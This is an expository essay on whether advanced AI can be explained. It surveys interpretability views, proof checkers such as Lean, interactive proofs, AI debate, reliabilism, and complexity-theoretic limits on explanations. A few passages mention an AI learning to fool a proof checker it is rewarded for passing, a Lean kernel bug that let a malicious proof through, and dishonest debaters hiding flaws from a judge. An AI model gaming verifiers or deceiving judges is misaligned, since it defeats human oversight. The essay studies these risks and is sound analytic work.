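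A more basic difficulty is that a compressed description can still be far too long to read. A language model is a compressed description of patterns in a much larger body of training text, and nobody can read the model. The argument from new cases shows that there is something to explain, but not how long the explanation will be.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi nevertheless build on it. They hold that a network that handles new cases already contains an explanation of its behavior, in the structures that turn its inputs into outputs, and that the researcher's job is to extract it. They call an explanation faithful if it matches the network's inner steps as well as its outputs. For example, two calculators might give the same answers, one by counting and the other by looking up sums in a table, but a faithful explanation of one would be false of the other.

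The view also assumes that people can understand what researchers extract. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this assumption the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Its strong form is that people can understand everything important for the behavior of an intelligence, provided that the intelligence belongs to some "explanatory complexity class". The weak form limits this claim to most of the important behavior. They offer no argument for either form and present the principle as a conjecture for others to prove or refute. They also leave the class undefined, which makes the strong form hard to test, because its defenders could say that any system people cannot understand falls outside the class.

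They acknowledge what depends on this conjecture. A model might rely on "alien concepts", which matter to its results but which nobody can translate into terms people understand. If such concepts were common, the attempt to explain networks to people might be fundamentally flawed. However, people may still be able to understand an unfamiliar concept, and some researchers are trying to teach people concepts taken from machines.

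### People as universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, whose 2011 book inspired the principle, gives a reason to believe it. He holds that people are universal explainers, who can understand anything that can be understood and are limited only by speed and memory. The idea resembles a well-established one about computers, that an old laptop can run any program a supercomputer can, given enough time and storage. If Deutsch is right, Yampolskiy is wrong to say that people are not smart enough for certain concepts. People would just need more time, better explanations or more storage, such as notebooks.

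The comparison with computers implies only that a person with enough paper could carry out every step of a language model's computation. That would just be tracing, as with Weinberg's mountain of tape. Deutsch's argument also requires that people can form any concept the explanation needs, which the theory of computation doesn't establish.

Limits of speed and memory may also be enough to prevent understanding. An explanation that takes a million years to absorb is useless to anyone alive, even if humans could understand it in principle. Notebooks can store the intermediate results, but the reader can still think about only a few chunks of information at a time.

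Deutsch's defenders can reply that a good explanation lets people skip most of the steps, just as a heating engineer can use temperature without tracking molecules. They can add that people learn to handle larger chunks of information as they study. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accordingly say that people could understand advanced AI systems if they had enough time, memory aids and concise explanations. But the dispute is about whether concise explanations exist.

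### Whether different minds arrive at the same concepts

Reading a network would be much easier if it used concepts that people already have. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth expects this to be common. His natural abstraction hypothesis starts from the observation that most details of a thing make no difference at a distance. The position of one water molecule in a kettle doesn't matter to someone across the kitchen, but the water's temperature does, because it determines when the kettle will whistle. Wentworth thinks the world determines which few quantities matter in this way, so very different minds will learn to track the same ones. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues mention his view as related to their own suggestion that the algorithms inside networks may reflect the world more than the quirks of a particular model.

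Some evidence comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, in which Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) compared how different networks represent the same things. For each picture, they listed the other pictures that one network represents most similarly and counted how many were also on another network's list. If the networks share four of their ten closest pictures, for example, the score is 0.4. Among 78 vision models, those that performed well on more tasks had more similar representations.

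Huh and colleagues also compared vision models with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its arrangement of the captions matched the vision models' arrangement of the pictures. They suggest that there are fewer ways to do many tasks well than to do a few, and that larger models are more likely to be able to learn the best way. They hypothesize that networks are converging on one shared statistical model of reality, which they compare to Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances. They accept that differences between the senses may limit this convergence, since touch can reveal an object's shape but not its color.

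Part of the apparent convergence may come from how researchers measure it. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) corrected the similarity scores for model size. According to *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026), this made the evidence for overall convergence much weaker, but the models still represented the same items as close neighbors. Similarly, two maps of a town might show the same shops next to each other but place the districts differently. Huh and colleagues had also measured close neighbors, so their observations may hold up better than their hypothesis of a single shared model of reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) also objects to that hypothesis on philosophical grounds, because models could share structures that are useful for their tasks without having found one underlying reality.

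Even strong convergence among AI systems would not make them readable. Pierucci and colleagues point out that two models trained separately could arrive at the same distinction even if people have no adequate concept for it. Readability depends on whether the models converge with people. Huh and colleagues cite studies that found substantial similarities between neural networks and brains, which makes some overlap with human concepts plausible. But these models learned largely from people's writing and photographs, so the overlap may come partly from the data. A system that learned mostly from its own experiments might have less in common with us.

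## The view that checking results can replace following the steps

Supporters of the third view of opacity hold that people can rightly rely on a process they cannot trace, provided they can check its output or a record of what it did. They generalize from cases like factoring. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes a tedious search, but checking the answer 83 × 97 takes one multiplication. The check is the same whether the answer came from a mathematician, a lucky guess or a neural network whose concepts people don't understand.

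The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann applies this view to software in the blog post *Prediction* (2025). He would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it, and he would prefer AI code with such a proof to handwritten code. In his view, it doesn't matter if the AI makes things up while looking for a proof, because a proof checker will reject any invalid attempt and the AI can try again.

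### How a proof checker works

Mathematicians usually write proofs in prose and skip steps that their readers can fill in. A proof checker can't fill them in, so it needs the proof in a formal language such as Lean. Here is a complete Lean proof in three lines:

```
theorem swap (P Q : Prop) (h : P ∧ Q) : Q ∧ P := by
  have hq : Q := h.right
  exact ⟨hq, h.left⟩
```

The first line is the statement that a proof *h* of "P and Q" can be turned into a proof of "Q and P". P and Q stand for any two claims, such as "the oven is hot" and "the dough has risen", and ∧ means "and". The second line takes the right-hand half of *h*, which is a proof of Q, and names it *hq*. The third line joins *hq* to the left-hand half of *h*, in the new order.

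Lean translates these lines into a fully explicit proof and passes it to a small program called the kernel, which checks that each step delivers exactly what the next one needs. Here the statement requires a proof of Q followed by a proof of P, and the last line supplies them in that order. If they were swapped, Lean would reject the theorem. The kernel checks a proof with millions of lines in the same way. As long as the kernel is correct, nobody has to trust the AI that wrote the proof or most of Lean's own code.

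Kernels can have bugs. As Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains, programmers have therefore written versions of Lean's kernel in several programming languages, since a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another. This precaution proved useful but imperfect in July 2026, when Ramana Kumar published an invalid AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about repeatedly halving a number if it is even, or tripling it and adding 1 if it is odd. The kernel accepted the disproof. The developers released a fix one hour after receiving a report of the bug, according to their account, which skybrian quotes on a web forum in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

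Lean FRO's *The Lean Language Reference* (2026), the manual from the nonprofit that develops Lean, explains that the bug allowed a malicious program to get a proof of any statement past the kernel. An independent checker called nanoda did not have this bug, but it had a different one, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both. The manual also describes another bug that led both the kernel and nanoda to accept the same false proof. (The developers believe that a third checker would have caught it.)

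The July bug takes deliberate trickery to exploit, so it casts little doubt on proofs that people write in good faith. AI proofs need more caution, because an AI that is rewarded whenever its proofs pass a checker may also learn to fool it. But programmers can examine and repair a small kernel far more easily than they can follow the network that wrote the proof.

### Whether the statement says what people meant

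A proof-checking kernel cannot check whether a formal statement matches what its author meant. Suppose a programmer wants proof that a program sorts lists of names, and writes the requirement as "the output is in alphabetical order". A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, because an empty list has no names out of order. The programmer also needed to require that the output contain the same names as the input.

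The cryptography company Succinct ran into this limit when it had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, formalize the arguments of a research paper. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that most of the human work went into the statements and definitions, which people reviewed over dozens of rounds. Stating a mathematical theorem may take only a few lines, but for a full cryptographic protocol, people may have to compare a thousand lines of Lean with what they meant. Even so, the company found this much easier than checking every argument in the paper by hand. Proof checkers can reduce what people need to read from the whole proof to the statement and its definitions.

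Checks also don't provide understanding. Lean's checker accepted the 17-million-line AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but the mathematician Alex Kontorovich said in the Associated Press article *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) that he did not yet understand the proof.

### Checking a computation by asking random questions

A proof checker reads every line of a proof. Since the 1980s, computer scientists have also studied interactive proofs, in which the checker looks at only a tiny part of the work. A powerful but untrusted prover makes a claim, and a much weaker verifier asks it questions that depend on random numbers. An honest prover can always convince the verifier of a true claim, but any prover, however clever, has only a small chance of convincing it of a false one.

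One such protocol checks a long sum. Take the formula

*f*(*x*, *y*) = 5*x* + 2*y* + 3*xy*

and add up its values for every combination of *x* and *y* in which each is 0 or 1. The four values are 0, 2, 5 and 10, so the correct total is 17. Suppose that a dishonest prover claims it is 20.

The verifier asks for the total over *y* alone, with *x* left as an unknown. The honest answer is *f*(*x*, 0) + *f*(*x*, 1) = 13*x* + 2. The verifier doesn't know this, but can put *x* = 0 and *x* = 1 into any answer and check whether the two results add up to the claimed total. The honest answer would expose the lie, because it gives 2 + 15 = 17 instead of the claimed 20. The prover therefore has to make up an answer that passes the check, such as 12*x* + 4, which gives 4 + 16 = 20.

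The verifier now picks a random number from 1 to 1,000, say 7, and substitutes it for *x*. The invented answer gives 88, while the correct one would have given 93. The prover must therefore defend a new false claim, that *f*(7, 0) + *f*(7, 1) = 88. When the verifier asks for *f*(7, *y*) with *y* left unknown, the prover can't give the correct answer, 35 + 23*y*, because it leads to 93. It invents 30 + 28*y*, which leads to 88. The verifier picks another random number, say 4, for *y*, and the invented answer gives 142. But with both numbers fixed, the verifier can calculate *f*(7, 4) from the original formula without the prover's help, and the result, 127, shows that the prover lied.

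The prover could have avoided detection only by luck. The true and invented answers are both straight lines (the verifier rejects anything else), and two different lines cross at most once. In the first round they cross at *x* = 2. If the verifier had picked 2, the new claim would have been true, and the prover could have answered honestly from then on. The chance of this is at most 1 in 1,000 per round, or 2 in 1,000 overall.

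For four values, this takes more work than adding them up. But a formula with 100 variables has about 10³⁰ combinations, too many for any computer to work through, and the verifier still needs only 100 rounds and one calculation at the end. If no variable is squared or raised to a higher power, and the random numbers are chosen from a million possible values, the chance that a false claim goes undetected is at most 100 in a million, or 1 in 10,000. Running the protocol twice reduces that to 1 in 100 million.

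In 1990 the cryptographer Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, proved which problems this method can check. IP is the class of problems whose answers a verifier can check through such a conversation, in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows within the same kind of limit, even if it needs an astronomically long time. Shamir's theorem, IP = PSPACE, states that the two classes are the same. For example, a verifier could check who can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, even on a board too large for anyone to search through all the possible games.

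The theorem applies only to problems that can be stated exactly and that the prover can solve. An AI that can't work out which player wins at Hex can't prove who wins. The verifier may also learn which player wins without learning how that player wins.

### Checking what a language model computed

Cryptographers have developed related proofs that a prover can send in a single message. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a prototype that produces such a proof to show that a particular language model generated a particular reply. Its developers tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights, about 17 billion of them active for each token. Checking the proof for a 1,024-token request took about 21 seconds on a single processor thread.

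Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that producing the proof takes roughly 70 to 95 times the computing time of ordinary prompt processing, and that the main benchmark checked only one generated token per request. The developers do not promise that their paper, their Lean statements and their running code all describe the same system, so somebody has to compare them by hand.

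A FlashProve proof verifies the record of a computation. It would reveal that a company had secretly substituted a cheaper model, but it would still be valid if the right model gave a false answer.

### Debate, and splitting an answer into parts

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed adapting the idea behind interactive proofs to the ordinary-language questions that people usually ask an AI. Two AIs debate in front of a human judge. Suppose one argues that a bridge design is safe and gives ten supporting claims. The other picks the claim it considers false, and the first must defend that claim with ten smaller ones. After ten rounds the full argument could contain ten billion small claims, but the judge has to settle only one, such as the strength of a certain bolt. Researchers hope that an honest debater can always steer toward a flaw in a false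 argument. The main known obstacle is that a dishonest debater can build an argument so complicated that its opponent cannot find the faulty step, even though it can tell the argument is wrong.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern neural networks, also hoped that the process by which an AI reaches its answers could be split into parts that people can interpret. In an October 2024 talk quoted by the Spanish technology site Xataka, he expressed this hope but doubted, for fundamental reasons, that people would ever interpret what happens inside the networks themselves, although they might find interesting clues. Auditors similarly examine a company's accounts without knowing what went on in the accountant's brain.

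An auditor can check accounts without knowing how they were prepared, by testing whether the figures add up. An AI's steps are useful in the same way if people can check each one, and then it hardly matters whether the AI actually used those steps to find its answer. If people can't check the steps and take them only as a description of how the AI reached its answer, they need to know that the description is true.

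### Relying on a track record

Many results, such as those of climate simulations, come with no proof and no steps that a person could check. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, ask what could justify scientists in believing such results. They start from philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compares such a process to a reliable espresso machine, where one good cup makes another likely, rather than an unreliable machine that makes a good cup only by luck. Durán and Formanek call their version of the theory "computational reliabilism". It holds that researchers may believe a simulation's results if the simulation is reliable, even though nobody can follow its steps.

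Durán and Formanek list four sources of evidence that a program is reliable. Researchers can test whether the program solves its equations correctly and whether its output matches measurements. They can build several different models and check whether they all give the same result. They can look at the past successes and failures of similar methods, and they can ask experts. Durán and Formanek consider the tests stronger evidence than expert opinion, but have no measure of how much each source contributes.

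These checks can be unreliable too. For example, a simulation of how neighborhoods become segregated is worthless if its starting positions come from a faulty random-number generator. Goldman's theory doesn't require anyone to know that a reliable process is reliable. Durán and Formanek think science needs more, so they also ask researchers for reasons to trust their testing methods. They admit they can't say where this chain of reasons ends. In practice, it may be enough for the chain to reach something people can inspect directly, such as a thermometer reading.

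Durán later extended the theory from simulations to algorithms in general, offering it as an alternative to justifying algorithms by showing how they work inside. In another paper, Durán contrasts algorithms with mathematical proofs, which mathematicians can and often do survey. A proof of 17 million lines is more like algorithms in this respect.

Some philosophers deny that complex programs must be opaque. Durán and Formanek quote Julian Newman, who blames opacity on poor software engineering and argues that well-designed programs, built from separate modules, are not opaque. Durán and Formanek reply that good engineering also creates opacity, because it deliberately hides details from programmers who don't need them. Newman's remedy is also hard to apply to a trained network, since nobody designed its parts.

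Philosophers commonly explain scientific knowledge through networks of trust between scientists, who rely on one another's work. In *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, Koskinen argues that this account doesn't cover the role opaque AI applications now play in producing knowledge, and that nobody has yet offered a satisfactory replacement.

Reliability is also an average, but people sometimes have to answer for single decisions. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* points out that they can't simply assume a system's results are correct, because an error could have serious moral and legal consequences. If a bank's system is right about 99% of mortgage applicants, the bank has good evidence about the system, but a rejected applicant can't tell from that evidence whether they are in the other 1%. A track record is a good guide only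 while new cases resemble the old ones and the system behaves in use as it did in tests.

### Where an exact specification exists

Proofs avoid these weaknesses, but only where somebody can write down exactly what counts as success. Mathematicians can usually do this, and programmers can do it for some properties of software. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the largest practical test so far, a project with the verification company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs reuse).

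Programmers already tested these libraries by fuzzing, or running them on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes. Fuzzing can't cover every input, because there are about 10²⁴ possible inputs of just ten bytes, and trying them all at a million a second would take about 38 billion years. Over a few weeks, Claude turned the existing tests into formal statements and wrote proofs of them, and the kernel of Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean, verified the proofs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that for every input under 64 megabytes, the tested programs finish normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

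Claude also found and patched bugs that ordinary testing had missed for years. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* ("Hidden errors in software"), one was in an image decoder and appeared only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than 2 gigabytes of memory.

The guarantees cover only 239 entry points, the places where the tests call the libraries. They apply to programs that do one thing at a time on a RISC-V chip, in a mathematical model of the Linux operating system. If real Linux differs from the model, or a program calls a library at some other point, the guarantees may not hold. The proofs also don't show that a library produces correct output, so an image decoder that turned every photograph into a gray square would pass as long as it never crashed.

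"Never crashes" is an unusually convenient requirement because it fits almost any program. Requirements for what a particular program should do are harder to obtain, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) gives some idea of how much they matter. Anthropic's researchers gave the model Claude Mythos 5 the code of older programs with 21 known logic bugs, which are places where a program breaks a rule it should follow. When the model had to infer the rules from the code and argue informally that the code obeyed them, it found eight of the bugs. When the researchers supplied the rules, it found all 21. With a second method, code review, supplying the rules raised the number from 11 to 20. Part of this improvement probably came from the hint, since someone who knows which rule a program breaks also knows roughly where to look.

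AI systems are getting better at inferring such rules. In code review without hints, Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15 of the bugs, while the older Claude Opus 4.5 found five. Newer models had memorized many of the older bugs from their training data, but Mythos 5.2 also did better on the nine bugs that no model recognized. It found five of them, and Opus 4.5 found one. If an AI writes the rules as well as the proof, people still have to decide whether those are the rules they want. Metz adds in *Cyber Defence* that designers can't foresee everything that will go wrong once people start using a program.

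An exact specification may not exist for public policy. Suppose an AI recommends a pension reform and predicts that people will be better off in 40 years. To state this prediction formally, someone would have to specify which people, by what measure, and how much one person's loss counts against another's gain. Voters disagree about all three, so no single statement could express what everyone meant. The result would also come decades after the decision, and there would be no identical country that had kept the old system to compare it with.

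People can still check the economic model's arithmetic, data and code. A track record helps with weather forecasts, because forecasters make thousands of them and soon learn which were right, but governments rarely repeat a pension reform under similar conditions. Debate doesn't need a formal statement, but it needs a judge who can settle the small claims at the end. A judge can look up the current retirement age, but economists themselves may disagree about whether workers will save less under the new rules.

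## What the theorems on explanation prove

Yampolskiy claims that no explanation of an advanced AI can be both fully accurate and comprehensible. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, and Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, have proved theorems close to this claim. They measure how complicated something is by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it. Other researchers have studied how much computation it takes to find a short explanation when one exists.

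### Kolmogorov complexity

Suzuki and Wang give the example of the string "01" repeated a million times. It has two million characters, but a program of 21 characters in the language Python prints it:

```
print("01" * 1000000)
```

A record of two million coin tosses, written as 0s and 1s, almost certainly has no such program. There are 2ⁿ possible records of *n* tosses, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs that are more than 10 bits shorter than the record. Each program prints at most one record, so fewer than one record in 1,000 has a program that much shorter. A record's complexity never much exceeds its length, because a program can contain the whole record and print it.

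Some programming languages describe a given string more briefly than others. For any two languages, the difference never exceeds a fixed number of bits, because a program in one can begin with a translator for the other. That number hardly matters for a string of a billion bits, but it is far larger than a single yes-or-no answer, so the Kolmogorov complexity of one such answer means very little.

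Finding a program that prints a string shows that the string's complexity is at most that program's length. But no method can find the exact complexity of every string. If one could, a short program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity exceeds a billion bits. This is a contradiction, because a string that complex can't be printed by a program shorter than a billion bits. The theorems about explanation therefore concern a quantity that nobody can calculate in general, and certainly not for a large AI model.

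### Why a simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere

Rao treats an AI system as a function from inputs to outputs. An explanation is a second function that approximates the first and has a low enough Kolmogorov complexity for people to understand. Rao's central theorem is that any explanation simpler than the system by more than a small constant gives a different output from the system for at least one input.

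The proof is short. If the explanation agreed with the model on every input, the two would be the same function, and the shortest program for the explanation would also compute the model. The model would then be no more complex than the explanation, which contradicts the assumption that the explanation is simpler.

The theorem is little more than a restatement of the definition of Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest perfect description. By definition, no shorter description can be perfect, and this is true of anything that can be described, including a railway timetable. The theorem also doesn't establish how often a simpler explanation is wrong. Suppose a calculator adds pairs of 20-digit numbers correctly, except that it gives a random answer for one randomly chosen pair. The explanation "it adds" is simpler than a full description of the calculator and is wrong for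 only about one pair in 10⁴⁰, so most people would call it excellent.

The size of a model's weight file sets only an upper limit on the model's complexity. Sheppard and colleagues trained a small transformer to divide in clock arithmetic. It has many thousands of weights, but if such a network answers every problem correctly, one line describes its outputs perfectly.

Rao's conclusion for lawmakers is that no regulator can have unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can understand and negligible error all at once. The theorems don't quite support this. They show that some error is unavoidable when the model is too complex, but the minimum error they establish is the smallest possible difference between two outputs, at a single input. That minimum doesn't grow as the model becomes more complex, and the calculator shows that the errors can be extremely rare. The theorems do imply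 that a law can't require explanations that are perfect and also shorter than the shortest perfect one. Rao's advice that regulators should say how much error they will accept is sensible either way.

Rao also studies how the length of an explanation grows with the number of inputs. A function is smooth if small changes in its inputs cause only small changes in its output. One can approximate a smooth function by cutting each input's range into ten slices and recording one output in a table for every combination of slices. The table has 1,000 entries for three inputs and 10¹⁰⁰ for 100 inputs. But if real data vary in only ten independent ways, a table of roughly 10¹⁰ entries may be enough, regardless of the number of inputs.

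These figures show how large a table gets, but a table is often a poor way to describe a function. The average of 100 numbers, for example, is a smooth function that can be described in one line. Rao also states a lower limit on the error of short explanations for all smooth functions, but it can't hold for all of them, because a function that always returns zero is smooth and has a short explanation with no error.

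### Suzuki and Wang's inequality

Suzuki and Wang prove a less obvious result, which connects the length of an explanation with how well the model does its task. They assume that the model assigns a probability to every possible answer to each question. Its log-loss is 0 bits when it gives the correct answer a probability of 1, and each halving of that probability adds 1 bit, so a probability of ¼ means a loss of 2 bits.

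They call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to compute the model's probability for every answer, as precisely as anyone wants. Averaged over all questions, and up to small terms, their inequality is:

log-loss + length of the explanation ≥ complexity of the correct answer, given the question

All three quantities are in bits. The one on the right is the length of the shortest program that prints the correct answer given the question. The small terms are a constant and a multiple of the logarithm of the explanation's length. If the shortest program for a typical answer is 1,000 bits long and the model's log-loss is 200 bits, a completely faithful explanation needs about 800 bits. A model that is good at a complex task therefore can't have an explanation that is both short and completely faithful.

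The proof turns the explanation into a program for the answer. It divides the line from 0 to 1 into segments, one for each possible answer, each as long as the model's probability for that answer. Any point inside a segment identifies its answer. Specifying a point takes about three binary digits if the segment has length 1/8, and about ten if it has length 1/1,024. In general, the number of digits is the log-loss plus at most four.

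Together, a fixed decoding program, the explanation and those digits form a program that prints the correct answer when given the question, so their combined length can't be less than that of the shortest such program. The decoder uses the explanation to compute the probabilities, redraws the segments, and prints the answer whose segment contains the point. Its length is the same for every model, so it belongs to the small terms.

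Rao's theorem limits explanations of a complex model, but it doesn't rule out building a simpler one. This inequality limits explanations of every model that does a complex task well, regardless of its design.

### How much the inequality requires

The inequality sets no minimum length for an explanation of a single decision. The answer to a mortgage application is one bit, much less than the constant among the small terms, so even an explanation of zero length satisfies the inequality.

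Longer answers don't help much. If a model always gives the same reply to a question, "the model gives this reply with probability 1", followed by the text of the reply, counts as a completely faithful explanation of what the model does with that question. This explanation is about as long as the reply and doesn't show why the model gives it. The definition of faithfulness covers only outputs. Suzuki and Wang point out that one can count the model's internal numbers as output, in which case the explanation must reproduce those too.

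The inequality becomes demanding when one explanation has to cover many questions. If a million yes-or-no questions are treated as one long question, and the correct answers follow no pattern, their joint complexity is about a million bits. A model that gives each correct answer a probability of 90% has a log-loss of about 0.152 bits per question, or 152,000 bits in total. A completely faithful explanation of its behavior on all the questions then needs about 848,000 bits. A person could read that much text, about 100 kilobytes, in an afternoon, but nobody could keep it in mind. For comparison, Suzuki and Wang cite the world record for memorizing digits of pi, which is 70,000 digits, or about 233,000 bits.

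A model that gives every answer to a million yes/no questions a probability of 50% has a log-loss of a million bits, and "it guesses" explains it completely. A perfect model can also have a short explanation if the correct answers follow a short rule, such as whether a given number is even, because their complexity is then low. How long an accurate model's explanation must be depends on how much pattern there is in the task.

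Nobody knows how complex real tasks are, and Suzuki and Wang accept that there is little hope of computing the complexity of an environment such as human language. They hypothesize that there is probably no short program that writes good text, because programs wrote poor text until large language models. That is plausible, at least for facts. No rule generates the birth dates of a million people, so a model that answers questions about them has to store the dates somehow. A full explanation of the model would have to include all the dates, though an answer to a narrower question might need none of them.

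Complexity that comes from pure chance doesn't lengthen an explanation. A million coin tosses have a complexity of about a million bits, but even the best predictor has a log-loss of a million bits, so both sides of the inequality grow by the same amount. "Each toss is heads with probability ½" is a complete explanation of that predictor. Similarly, there are many good ways to word a reply to an email, and the choice among them adds about as much to the log-loss as to the complexity. The explanation only has to include what a model can predict and no short rule covers.

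Suzuki and Wang show in an appendix that a complicated world can also have a very good simple model. Their example starts with a simple list of probabilities and moves a tiny amount of probability from one outcome to another whose name is a billion random digits long. A full description of the new list must specify that name, so it is very long. But a model that ignores the change has a short explanation and predicts almost perfectly. They therefore measure the complexity of typical answers, because the complexity of the whole list of true probabilities would be a poor guide to how long the explanation of a good model has to be.

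The inequality also covers only explanations that leave nothing out. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge this and leave incomplete explanations to future work. Their theorem does not constrain the length of an explanation that is right in 99.9% of cases. They recommend explaining only the parts of a model's behavior that matter for its use. They also advise governments to assume that explanations of AI will always be incomplete. This is probably good advice for large models, but it depends on their hypothesis about real tasks as well as on the theorem.

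### Short explanations that nobody can follow

Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so a description can count as simple and still be useless to people. A program a few pages long could play perfect chess by following every possible continuation to the end of the game and choosing a move that leads to the best result it can force. An AI that always made the same moves would therefore have a short and completely faithful explanation. But chess has more than 10⁴⁰ possible positions, and a computer that examined a billion of them every second would need more than 10²³ years to get through them all.

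In 1988, the physicist Charles Bennett proposed a measure of this hidden work, known as logical depth. The logical depth of an object is roughly the time that its shortest program takes to produce it. (The exact definition takes the fastest program among those that are at most a few bits longer than the shortest. Otherwise, saving a single bit could change the depth enormously.)

Depth and complexity can vary independently. The string "01" repeated a million times is simple and shallow, since a short program prints it quickly. A record of coin tosses is complex but also shallow, because its shortest program just prints it. A complete list of perfect chess moves is simple and, as far as anyone knows, extremely deep. The colors in the middle column of Rule 30 may also be deep, if Wolfram is right that there is no shortcut to them.

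A short program can fail as an explanation because of depth. A player who asks why a move is good wants a reason that makes most of the search unnecessary, like Yampolskiy's example of a queen sacrifice that forces checkmate in 12 moves. Some positions have such a reason, but others may not. A short program that finds the best move in every position doesn't help anyone tell which positions have one.

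Suzuki and Wang name running time as a limitation of their work. They note that modern models reuse their weights many times, so they perform even more computations than they have weights. Their theorem limits only the length of an explanation. A theorem about explanations that people can follow would also have to limit the work left to the reader.

### What it costs to find a reason for a decision

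Even when a short explanation exists, someone has to find it. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) studies how hard this is for a computer. Its example is a journal that lets a program accept or reject papers. The editor might tell a rejected author that better motivation and two fewer formulas would have got the paper accepted. The editor might instead say that the program rejects every paper with more than ten pages and small type, or that it accepts only one in 20 of the papers that cite nothing from the journal.

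Barceló and colleagues turned these into exact questions about programs that take yes-or-no facts and give a yes-or-no decision. They compared decision diagrams, linear scores and neural networks. A decision diagram checks one fact at a time and branches on the result, as a decision tree does. A linear score adds up points for each fact and compares the total with a threshold.

| Question | Decision diagram | Linear score | Neural network |
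|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that would reverse the decision? | Fast | Fast | Hard (NP-complete) |
| Do these facts alone guarantee the decision? | Fast | Fast | Hard (coNP-complete) |
| What is the smallest set of facts that guarantees it? | Hard (NP-complete) | Fast | Harder still (Σ₂ᵖ-complete) |
| How many of the possible cases with these facts would the program accept? | Fast | Hard (#P-complete) | Hard (#P-complete) |

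"Fast" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the program's size. "Hard" means that, under standard assumptions, no method is fast for every program of that kind. The main assumption is P ≠ NP, or roughly that some problems have no fast solution even though a computer can quickly check a proposed answer. The NP-complete problems are the hardest of these. For coNP-complete problems, a computer can quickly check a counterexample. For Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems, even checking a proposed answer is hard. For #P-complete problems, the answer is a count.

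If a bank judges applicants on 100 facts, having no income guarantees rejection when no combination of the other 99 facts could lead to approval. If the bank uses a linear score, this can be checked by giving an imaginary applicant with no income the most favorable value for each of the other facts and seeing whether the total reaches the threshold. In a neural network, the most favorable value of one fact may depend on all the others, so there is no obvious best applicant to test. If each fact has two possible values, there are 2⁹⁹ combinations, and trying a billion a second would take about 20 trillion years.

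Checking whether a proposed reason guarantees a neural network's decision is itself hard, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to let an AI find explanations and have people check them. Factoring is different because the factors are hard to find but easy to check. A proposed reason can still be refuted with one counterexample.

Testing a program on sample images can understate how many inputs it needs. In *Less Is Harder Than More*, Simas (2026) examined a program that recognizes handwritten digits from images divided into 16 blocks, each with four possible values. Eleven of the blocks were enough to reproduce every decision on 510 test images, but 15 were necessary for all 4.3 billion possible images. Simas proves that checking whether a program can do without even one of its inputs is coNP-complete in general. The check was manageable here because the program was a decision tree, and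 each branch covers a large group of images at once.

These results concern how much computation an explanation takes, which is only loosely related to what people find readable. Finding the smallest sufficient set of facts is hard for decision diagrams, though many people consider tree-like programs the easiest to read. Barceló and colleagues don't claim that their measure is the right definition of interpretability, but they show that it mostly agrees with common opinion, since all the questions are harder for neural networks than for decision diagrams. They also prove that some questions are harder for deep networks than for shallow ones.

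### Finding the smallest circuit

Researchers often search a neural network for a circuit, meaning the part of the network that does a particular job. In *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) proved that finding the smallest set of neurons that gives the same output as the whole network is NP-hard, which means at least as hard as the NP-complete problems. This is true whether the outputs must match for a single input or for every possible input.

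Trying every possible set of neurons is infeasible even in a modest network. A network of 1,000 neurons contains about 3 × 10⁴¹ different sets of 20. Knowing that the circuit is small would help, but Adolfi and colleagues show that the problem is still hard in general.

The proof by Adolfi and colleagues uses a well-known puzzle, which is to decide from a list of who knows whom in a town whether some group of *k* people all know one another. Computer scientists already knew that this puzzle is NP-complete. The proof shows how to turn any such list into a network with one neuron for each person, one for each pair who know each other, and two more. The weights are set so that some circuit of *k*(*k* − 1)/2 + *k* + 2 neurons gives the right output exactly when the town has such a group. For a group of five, the circuit has 10 + 5 + 2 = 17 neurons. A fast way to find the smallest circuit in any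 network would therefore also solve the puzzle quickly for any town.

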